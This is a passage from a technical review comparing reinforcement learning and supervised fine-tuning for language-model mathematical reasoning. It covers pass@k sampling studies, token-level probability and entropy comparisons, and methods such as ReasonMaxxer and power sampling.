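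More data closed the rest of the gap. Hou and colleagues first gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, and its general reasoning scores came close to RL's. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, SFT matched or beat RL. This is surprising if RL's advantage comes from making wrong solutions less likely, because SFT improved after imitating them. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these wrong solutions contain correct intermediate steps.

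They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rarely used solution methods. Their theoretical analysis of shallow transformers predicts that SFT generalises worse than RL when its data covers too few methods, and can match RL when the data covers enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, SFT run to convergence keeps only the strategies that appear in its data, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems.

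These experiments suggest that SFT on suitable data can provide much of RL's benefit. RL is still useful, though, because it often produces the most suitable data. Hou and colleagues needed an RL-trained model to write some of their solutions. SFT on continually refreshed correct solutions is also close to a simple form of RL.

### Solutions that the model never samples

RL can reinforce only what the model samples, so a solution whose initial probability is exactly zero stays at zero. Wu and colleagues (2025) stress this limit in *The Invisible Leash*. SFT can train the model on a teacher's solutions even if the model would never sample them itself.

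The starting probability is almost never exactly zero, because a language model gives every token some positive probability. Zeros arise mainly when researchers restrict sampling, as when Abdulsalam and colleagues let their model choose only among its five most probable tokens at each step.

A solution with a very small probability can fail to appear during a training run. In Huan and colleagues' RL run, each problem received about 24 rollouts on average, so a solution that the model writes once in a thousand attempts would have had about a 2% chance of appearing even once.

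However, the probability can rise before the solution ever appears, because training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so the probability of a full solution is about 0.1%. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, that probability becomes about 35%, and RL can reinforce the solution directly. The size of this effect depends on whether the steps carry over between problems, which the argument about zero probability does not cover.

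### When the final answer is enough to teach the steps

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) ask when a model can learn a correct chain of steps from a reward for the final answer alone. In their mathematical model, a language model already has a fixed set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. Their task-advantage ratio is the chance of a correct final answer when the model uses a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance when it does not. Training makes the model more likely to use that skill at that step if the ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1.

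This is another form of the comparison between correct and wrong solutions. In the group of eight above, two of the five solutions with the pattern were correct (40%), and so were two of the three without it (67%). The ratio of these rates is 0.6, so training makes the pattern less likely. However, the training rule in Barzilai and colleagues' proof uses only correct solutions and resamples until it finds one, so their result is as much about continually refreshed RFT as about GRPO.

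Training finds the correct chain if, at every step, the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α > 0, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. The bound on the number of training updates grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a solution roughly quadruples the bound. The bound also grows as the starting probability of the right choices falls, and when that probability is low, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

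The margin depends on the problem. Suppose the model must learn which of d binary inputs to multiply together. One wrong choice reduces the final answer to a coin flip, however many of the other choices are right. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 500,000 for 20 inputs, and learning takes exponentially long. If each mistake instead halves the chance of a correct answer, the margin is at least 1 however long the solution is. Barzilai and colleagues expect real mathematics to be closer to the second case, because language models sometimes recover from a wrong step, but they did not measure the margin in a real model.

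RL can also settle on a bad method even when the starting model sometimes samples the good one. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. Let p be the model's chance of writing 1 at each step. If the first digit is 1, the answer is correct with probability p. If it is 2, the answer is correct with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 first is more likely to succeed only when p is above one third. Below that, training converges on 2, 2, which is correct half the time. This happens to a model with p = 0.3, even though 9% of its samples at the start are 1, 1, the answer that is always correct.

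Training on examples before RL can help with problems that would otherwise take exponentially long to learn. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* studies a similar task, predicting the parity of d bits, with simple linear models. The models learn it efficiently through RL if the earlier training data included long demonstrations, which can be rare as long as their share of the data does not shrink exponentially with d.

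Barzilai and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed set of skills, which is its main departure from real models. Under this assumption, training only changes which skills the model uses, so the theorem can't serve as evidence that RL creates no new ones. The theorem also assumes that solutions have a fixed length and that training can adjust the choices at one step without affecting other steps, whereas a real network shares its weights across all steps.

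### Learning to backtrack

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that RL can greatly outperform SFT when a problem requires search. The paper represents reasoning as finding a path through a maze. W branches lead from a fork to dead ends, one of which is the target. Each branch has K sections, each with L parallel routes between the same two points. The starting model encodes the map and picks at random among the available moves, including moves backwards.

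SFT trains on shortest paths to the target, which never turn back. It teaches the model to keep going forwards but doesn't change what it does after a dead end, so the model still picks moves at random on its way out of a wrong branch. Each time it has crossed a section backwards, L of the L + 1 available moves lead forwards again, and any one of them sends it all the way back to the dead end. RL trains on paths the model generates itself, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every move, so the model learns to keep moving backwards until it has left the wrong branch.

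Wei and Kim prove that the number of moves needed is proportional to W × K for the RL model and to W × L^K for the SFT model. In their simulation with 15 branches, 15 sections and 5 routes, the RL model took about 900 moves on average. For the SFT model, the factor L^K would be 5^15, or about 30 billion.

Much of this gap depends on the model's limited memory. It chooses each move using only the previous one, with no information about which target it must reach. A transformer can use everything it has written, so it could detect branches it has already tried. When Wei and Kim add an outside program that prevents repeated moves, the SFT model takes only about L times as many moves as the RL model. Their proof also assumes idealised training with exact average updates, and a length penalty that many mathematics experiments do not use.

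The assumption about SFT data matters most when comparing the theory with real training. Textbook solutions resemble the shortest paths because they rarely include failed attempts. Solutions from a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 often include false starts and corrections. Wei and Kim prove that SFT on the RL model's full paths, including the backtracking, makes the model as efficient as RL does. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues' SFT model did far better when the teacher's solutions included its long reasoning.

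## Studies that sample many solutions

RL can reinforce only solutions that the model samples, so its results depend on how often the starting model already writes correct ones. Researchers measure this by sampling hundreds or thousands of solutions per problem from a model before and after training. In most of these studies, RL greatly raises accuracy on a single try. With many tries, however, the trained model solves few problems that the starting model couldn't, and it often fails on some that the starting model could solve.

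### Reading a pass@k score

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a probability p = 5% of being correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If RL raises p to 60%, pass@1 rises by 55 percentage points but pass@64 rises by less than 4, because 64 samples usually included a correct solution before RL. If RL instead raised p from zero to 60%, pass@64 would rise from 0 to nearly 100%. A large k therefore helps separate problems that the model solves more reliably after RL from problems that it could not solve before.

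A test score averages pass@k over many problems, so the model that scores higher at k = 1 can score lower at a larger k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of tries. Its average is 5% at k = 1 and 96% at k = 64. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 100% and lowers it on the second to zero, the average is 50% at every k, which is higher than the base model's at k = 1 but lower at k = 64.

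If all n samples fail, p may still be above zero. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 samples and 0.04% for 8,192.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared released RL models with their base models, which were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The six tests ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. The RL models led with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every test once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

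They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives scores in percent.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

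Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps, so overfitting may explain part of the loss. RL does not always narrow coverage, the set of problems a model can solve in many tries. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on this task, pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three of the models scored slightly above the base model.

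RL also makes a model's output less varied, which could by itself lower the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, until the RL model's output was as varied as the base model's. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the difference.

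Distillation did widen coverage. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above the base model at every number of samples, k, that Yue and colleagues tested. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL more closely by training that base model on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At k = 256, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests, while the RL model solved fewer on four and more on two. On Minerva, RL led SFT by 40.8% to 36.0% at k = 1, but SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2% at k = 256. This fits the theory that written solutions can teach a model methods it would hardly ever sample.

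### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues reply in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments may have stopped before real exploration began and trained on too narrow a range of tasks. They ran RL for much longer on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. To keep the model from settling on a few solutions too soon, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. They reported that the longer training enlarged the set of problems the model could solve and produced new patterns of reasoning, although pass@k fell in some cases.

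Wu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote *ProRL*, later tested two versions of that model on 1,547 mathematics problems, with thousands of samples per problem. The first version solved 5 problems that the starting model had missed but failed on 56 that the starting model had solved. For the second version, these numbers were 9 and 62. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 samples per problem, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems and the first RL version solved 25.

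The starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 problems, so the raw counts make new successes look rarer than they were. The second version solved 6.6% of the remaining 136 problems and failed to solve 4.4% of those the starting model had solved. A harder set of problems would better test whether long RL training can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The second version gained more outside mathematics, with 39 new successes, but it also lost 113. The first kept its lead at the largest k on three kinds of puzzle, including one form of graph colouring, which requires colouring linked points so that no two neighbours match. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, RL raised single-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 tries.

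*ProRL*'s results on training length remain disputed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first narrows coverage, as the model exploits solutions it already favours, and later widens it as training shifts towards exploration. Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall throughout 450 steps, which may have been too few to reach the later widening. But Wu and colleagues found the reverse on AIME 2025 and Minerva, where coverage rose partway through training and then ended below its starting level.

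### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k in mathematics usually depends on the final answer alone. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Language models can guess much better because they can often rule out implausible answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such successes hide what RL adds. They count a solution only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. Because there were too many solutions to read by hand, they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times and checked some of its judgments themselves.

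They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with RL. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter count, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. RL had little advantage under the stricter count on MATH500 and AMC 2023, another competition, where the base model soon found sound solutions. It had no advantage on Minerva.

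Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples, where a correct answer is most likely to be a guess. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of the six problems that remained after they removed those with easily guessed answers and one ambiguous case. That AIME sample is very small. Wen and colleagues' comparison is larger but relies on a fallible judge. The judge requires reasoning to be complete as well as correct, so it may reject a base model's short solution for skipping steps.

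Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. GRPO reinforces any pattern that is more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so sound reasoning becomes more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

This argument explains a change in how often a model reasons soundly, which is compatible with elicitation. Under the same argument, faulty reasoning can persist on easy problems, where it often leads to the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

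### Finishing, reliability and reach

An RL model can also score higher because it finishes more of its solutions. Tests limit the length of each solution (the token budget), and a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) measured how much of RL's gain comes from finishing more solutions. It tested 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their starting models on physics and mathematics, sampling eight solutions per problem from each model.

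Accuracy equals the share of solutions that the model finishes multiplied by reliability, the share of finished solutions that are correct. Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its solutions and gets 80% of those right, for an accuracy of 40%. After RL, it finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for an accuracy of 68%. Under Yang's formula, finishing more solutions accounts for (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.85, or 25.5 points, of the 28-point gain, and higher reliability accounts for 0.50 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 2.5 points.

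Yang treats a third part, reach, separately. To calculate it, Yang takes the RL model's accuracy on problems where the starting model finished all eight solutions and got every one wrong. Yang then subtracts the starting model's accuracy on problems where the RL model finished all eight and got every one wrong, because either model can miss a solvable problem by chance in eight samples.

At budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy, whether accuracy rose or fell. The starting models could often have solved the problems with more tokens. On problems where the RL models finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token budget, they averaged 68%, compared with 44% for the starting models. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on the same problems.

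Yang also tested each pair at the length limit used to train its RL model. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model finished at least 93% of its physics solutions within that limit. RL raised reliability in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more solutions added 0.2 points. In the other four pairs, where the starting model often ran out of tokens, finishing more solutions added 7.8 points and greater reliability added 0.2.

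Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets, and averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Yang took more samples or read the solutions in 144 cases where only the RL model had solved a physics problem. These checks confirmed only five cases in which the starting model had failed at the physics. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when given more tries.

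Yang's definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it left even one of its eight solutions unfinished, which lowers reach. Any RL gain on those problems counts as finishing or reliability instead. Among the pairs that Yang sampled again, counting these problems as unsolved would have raised reach above 2 points for only one model, the second version of ProRL. Its reach would have been 6.7 points, so long training may have added more than the main result suggests.

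All 20 models were built on models that already wrote long reasoning before answering, and many of those starting models had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation had probably widened their coverage, and their long solutions made token limits especially important. Yang's results therefore do not establish what RL adds to a plain base model, which Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics.

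### Planning and carrying out the steps

Greater reliability could come from choosing a better approach or from making fewer mistakes in carrying it out. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They trained three Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each solution to a MATH500 problem included the essential steps ("planning") and whether it carried them out correctly ("execution").

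Even the model with 0.5 billion parameters had a valid plan for most problems. GRPO improved execution at all three sizes and had a smaller effect on planning. It mostly removed basic errors in mathematics and logic, and did not reduce errors in high-school mathematics. Qin and colleagues also define a third skill, verification (finding and correcting one's own mistakes), but did not measure it. Their conclusion about planning may not extend to harder problems, since most MATH500 problems have one standard approach with only three or four steps.

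The gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose by about 35 percentage points on test problems it had solved about 60% of the time before training. After training, it still solved none of the test problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 tries. RL also made accuracy much less sensitive to temperature. Higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, caused many mistakes on easy problems before training and far fewer afterwards.

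Yang found a similar pattern in physics. A language model compared correct RL solutions with the starting model's failures and picked out the step that made the difference. In 26 cases where it found such a step, the step also appeared in other samples from the starting model. In 17 of them, the starting model had written the step in a wrong solution without following it through. This supports the idea that RL makes a model use familiar steps more reliably, although no person checked the language model's readings.

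### Fewer wrong solutions and more correct ones

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) measured how varied solutions were by drawing 256 per competition problem from released models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and grouping those with similar text. RL reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, whether it followed pretraining or SFT, and also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. SFT on solutions from a stronger model added distinct correct solutions, but many wrong ones remained. Matsutani and colleagues argue that SFT followed by RL works well because SFT supplies new solutions and RL then makes the wrong ones rarer.

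Higher accuracy explains part of the drop in distinct wrong solutions. A model that improves from 10% to 50% accuracy writes 128 wrong solutions in 256 tries instead of about 230, so it would probably have fewer distinct ones even if its mistakes were just as varied. The drop in distinct correct solutions is more informative, because RL usually increased the total number of correct ones. Still, a model can lose one of two methods for a problem and remain able to solve it. And because the grouping compares wording, it may count two versions of the same method as different solutions.

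They found a similar contrast at the level of individual steps. They sorted sentences from all the models into 2,000 groups by meaning and counted how often each model used each group. RL concentrated the model's solutions on fewer kinds of sentence, while SFT spread them more evenly across the groups.

### Resampling without training

Pass@k gives a model credit for one correct solution among many, but a user who doesn't know the answer still has to pick it out. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du favour solutions that the base model gives higher probability, with no training and no answer checker. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete solution to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Because there are too many possible solutions to list,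 the method repeatedly rewrites parts of one and tends to keep the more probable version.

Yang lists power sampling among the methods that reproduce much of RL's gain. Power sampling's success is stronger evidence for elicitation than a high pass@k, because it suggests the base model often already gives correct solutions a higher probability than wrong ones. The method can't help when the model's most probable solutions are wrong, and it takes much more computation per answer than ordinary sampling.

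### How the number of samples affects the conclusion

RL can make a problem solvable in practice by improving steps that the model could already do. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of a problem with five independent steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of a full solution from 0.24% to about 17%.

Whether this counts as a new capability depends on k, the number of samples. With a 0.24% chance of success per sample, the starting model would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, so a study with 128 samples would probably classify the problem as newly solvable. With 2,048 samples, the starting model would almost certainly solve it at least once, and the same improvement would count as elicitation.

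Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented systems of algebra. They trained models with GRPO on single operations only, then gave them problems that combined two to five. After training, the models solved 22.6% of the problems that the starting models had never solved in 128 samples in at least one try in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. They call this a new capability, but accept that RL may not have taught the models any new knowledge.

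Sampling can't show how a model became better at a step. RL might have changed the computation behind that step, or made the model use an existing computation more often, and either change could produce the same pass@k scores at every k.

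## Studies that compare outputs token by token

To see which token choices training has changed, which pass@k scores don't show, researchers compare a model's next-token probabilities before and after training. RL changes the preferred token at only a few percent of positions, and it usually promotes a token that the base model already ranked near the top. SFT on a teacher's solutions changes the preferred token at many more positions. A few changed tokens can require a lot of learning, so the small number of changes is not enough to support some researchers' conclusion that RL teaches the model little.

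### Giving both models the same text

Researchers compare a base model with the trained model by taking one finished solution and having both models predict each token from the same preceding text. If each model wrote its own solution, the texts would diverge at the first different token, and later tokens would no longer line up. At every position, researchers record whether the models prefer the same token, where the trained model's preferred token ranks in the base model's predictions, and how much the two models' probabilities differ.

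They also measure how uncertain the model is, using entropy. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the tokens in its vocabulary, the entropy at that position is

H = − [ p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ]

with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is about 0.06 when one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

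Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. More than half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Tokens with high average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Tokens with low average entropy were mostly word endings and parts of code or formulas.

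The results depend on which model wrote the text. When the RL model wrote the solution, the base model predicts each token from the RL model's earlier tokens, so its predictions may match steps it would never have reached alone.

### How many tokens RL changes

Akgül and colleagues compared four RL-trained models with the three base models they came from, using the base models' greedy solutions to MATH500. Three of the RL models were trained with GRPO and the fourth with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to help estimate advantages.

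| Base model and RL method | New choice in base model's top five | New choice outside top five | Mean rank of new choice | Entropy compared with unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

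The second and third columns give shares of all positions. The paper's table includes a few new choices from outside the top five, although according to its text there were none. These choices make up about 1% of the changes in the GRPO models and 3% in the PPO model, where one occurs about every 830 tokens.

When RL changes the model's top choice of token, the new choice must have ranked second or lower in the base model. The mean rank was between 2.14 and 2.39, so RL promoted the base model's second choice in most cases.

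High entropy at the positions where RL changes the token choice is not enough to show that RL singles out important decisions, because close choices are also easier to reverse. If the base model gives two tokens 51% and 49%, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the natural log of their ratio has to move by about 4.6. Even a small random change to the weights would therefore reverse choices mainly where the model was uncertain.

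In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models' full next-token probabilities instead of only their top choices. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint of the two distributions and ranges from 0 to about 0.69. They mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, using the RL-trained models' own solutions to AIME 2024. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO.

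The measurement misses some changes because, at each position, Meng and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 70%. For example, if RL lowered a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.75, the measured divergence would be zero, because that token would be the only one kept for both models. However, they found a similar pattern when they used estimates of the full probabilities.

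DAPO improved the model more than SimpleRL and changed it more. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 8.2% to 44.8% with DAPO and to 25.5% with SimpleRL. DAPO sometimes changed predictions the base model was confident in, while SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, about 5% of the DAPO model's top choices had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, compared with almost none of the SimpleRL model's.

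The limit on each update explains part of this difference. DAPO's clip allows larger increases in a token's probability than standard GRPO's. When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO under both limits, the tighter one changed fewer positions and promoted fewer improbable tokens, so the small number of changes is partly due to the training settings.

### Swapping tokens between models

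To test whether the changed tokens account for the higher accuracy, Akgül and colleagues had the base model write greedily and replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy matched the RL model's exactly in all four pairs. The procedure guarantees this match, although they describe it as causal evidence. Every token is the RL model's preferred one, either because the models agreed or because it was swapped in, so the result is the solution the RL model would have written by itself. Two unrelated models with the same vocabulary would also match. The informative finding is that few swaps were needed.

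A control experiment used random tokens from the base model's 20 most likely candidates at the same positions. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. This control is weak because many of the 20 candidates would be poor continuations, whereas RL usually picks the second most likely one.

A second test by Akgül and colleagues is more useful because its outcome was not guaranteed. They used the RL model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, and kept the base model's token everywhere else. This matched the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model, came close to that of the PPO model, and recovered a substantial part of the gain in the other two pairs. In these models, the changes at uncertain positions therefore produced much or all of the improvement. But the RL model supplied the tokens at those positions, so the test doesn't show that the base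 model could have chosen them.

Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the base model and the RL model during sampling, at positions where the divergence between the two exceeded a small threshold. They limited the number of swaps, and once a solution reached the limit, the original model finished it alone. The table gives the average number of swaps per solution that raised the base model to about the RL model's accuracy, or lowered the RL model to about the base model's. It counts only swaps that changed the token.

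| RL model | Test | RL tokens put into base model's solutions | Accuracy | Base tokens put into RL model's solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 to over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 to under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 to over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 to under 4 |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 to over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 to under 8.5 |
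| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5 to over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 to under 4.5 |

This test has a milder form of the same problem if the number of swaps is unlimited, because swapping tokens at every position where the models clearly differ must produce text much like the second model's. For a version that swaps wherever the KL divergence between the models exceeds a threshold, Meng and colleagues prove that the remaining difference is at most the threshold multiplied by the average number of tokens not swapped.

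In the results with fewer swaps, accuracy rose steadily with the number of RL tokens. Even the first few helped, although the base model wrote everything after them. The gain therefore came from many separate token choices, and the base model could often benefit from a better start.

Some of these choices were not recognisably about mathematics. Most of the base model's tokens that lowered the RL model's accuracy were plausible, and many meant nearly the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced. Apparently, a small difference in wording can lead the model towards a different solution.

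### Training on uncertain tokens only

Wang and colleagues tested how much uncertain positions matter during training. They trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, once using every token for updates and once using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
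| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Leaving out four fifths of the tokens during training did no harm and seemed to help the larger models. The models trained this way also wrote longer solutions, so part of their advantage may come from the extra reasoning. On AIME 2024, the largest averaged about 12,200 tokens per solution, compared with 9,600 for the same-size model trained on all tokens.

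Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. This is unsurprising, because a token that already has a probability of 0.99 gives a very small update. Still, the experiment shows that RL can get its full benefit without training directly on most tokens.

RL also largely preserved where the model was uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B's entropy on the same text before and after RL, and about 87% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were the same, compared with 20% expected by chance. They repeated the training comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, which needed SFT first because it solved only about 1% of the training problems. Updating only on uncertain tokens again did better, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that they consider the result less convincing.

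Akgül and colleagues went further and dropped the repeated sampling of RL. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, works as follows.

1. Sample 20 solutions to each of 150 problems from the base model and check the answers.
2. Keep 50 problems with both correct and wrong solutions, which gives 1,000 solutions.
3. Mark the positions where the base model's entropy is above a threshold, usually a few percent of the tokens.
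4. At those positions, make the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to the solution's advantage.
5. At all other positions, penalise any move away from the base model's probabilities.

Training makes one pass over the solutions and adjusts only a small set of added weights, because a similar set had been enough to reproduce an RL model's accuracy. For each starting model, the table compares the trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests with that of the best released RL model Akgül and colleagues tested.

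| Starting model | Before training | ReasonMaxxer | Best RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 47.6 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9 | 40.1 | 35.6 |

ReasonMaxxer cost $25 to train at the largest size, compared with an estimated $103,000 for the best RL model. Its gains over the starting models are large for so little data, which is good evidence that a model can improve considerably by changing how it uses skills it already has.

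The comparison with RL is less reliable, because the RL models scored much lower here than in other tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the best RL model in the Qwen2.5-32B row, scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, but Luo and colleagues list a published score of 48.1%. SimpleRL's 32-billion-parameter model also scored 6.7%, compared with 25.5% in Meng and colleagues' test. The prompt or a length limit may have lowered these scores. ReasonMaxxer's 11.7% under the same conditions therefore doesn't show that it could match the RL models at their best.

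ReasonMaxxer's large lead over the RL model on Qwen3-4B is also doubtful. It depends on AMC 2023, where the RL model scored 5.0%, below the untrained model's 21.6%. On the four tests other than AMC and AIME, the RL model averaged 59.2% and ReasonMaxxer 57.2%.

ReasonMaxxer, which Akgül and colleagues call RL-free, uses an answer checker and the same kind of advantage as GRPO. It resembles one round of GRPO on stored solutions, limited to uncertain tokens. Wrong solutions mattered as much as they do in the theory of GRPO. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B only on correct solutions raised its MATH500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%. These results are therefore stronger evidence against needing fresh samples throughout training than against needing to compare correct and wrong solutions.

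It is also unsettled whether training should concentrate on the tokens RL changes most. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on tokens whose probabilities were changing quickly, and separately with extra weight on those changing slowly. Average accuracy on three competitions was 45.1% with the first weighting and 44.9% with the second, compared with 42.5% for ordinary DAPO. If the fast-changing tokens were the main source of improvement, the first weighting should have done clearly better.

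### How much SFT changes

SFT changes the model's predictions far more than RL does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues compared their two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with the base model. On MATH500, the KL divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for a model given SFT on solutions without long reasoning. On instruction following, the gap was proportionally wider, at 0.019 and 0.283. They also measured how far each token in the trained model's text moved in rank relative to the base model, which averaged 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for SFT.

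In one example, a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens had changed rank in the RL model's answer and 390 in the SFT model's. These raw counts exaggerate the contrast if the SFT answer was longer. Many of the changed tokens in the SFT answer were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suggests that the model had learned its teacher's style of reasoning. The SFT model also used these words when writing a resignation email, which needs little such reasoning.

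*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) coloured each token by how much its probability had changed after training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT changed probabilities throughout the solution, while RL changed them for a small subset of tokens and left numbers and mathematical statements mostly unchanged. Yet both methods raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by similar amounts, from 34.0% to 47.3% with SFT and 49.4% with RL.

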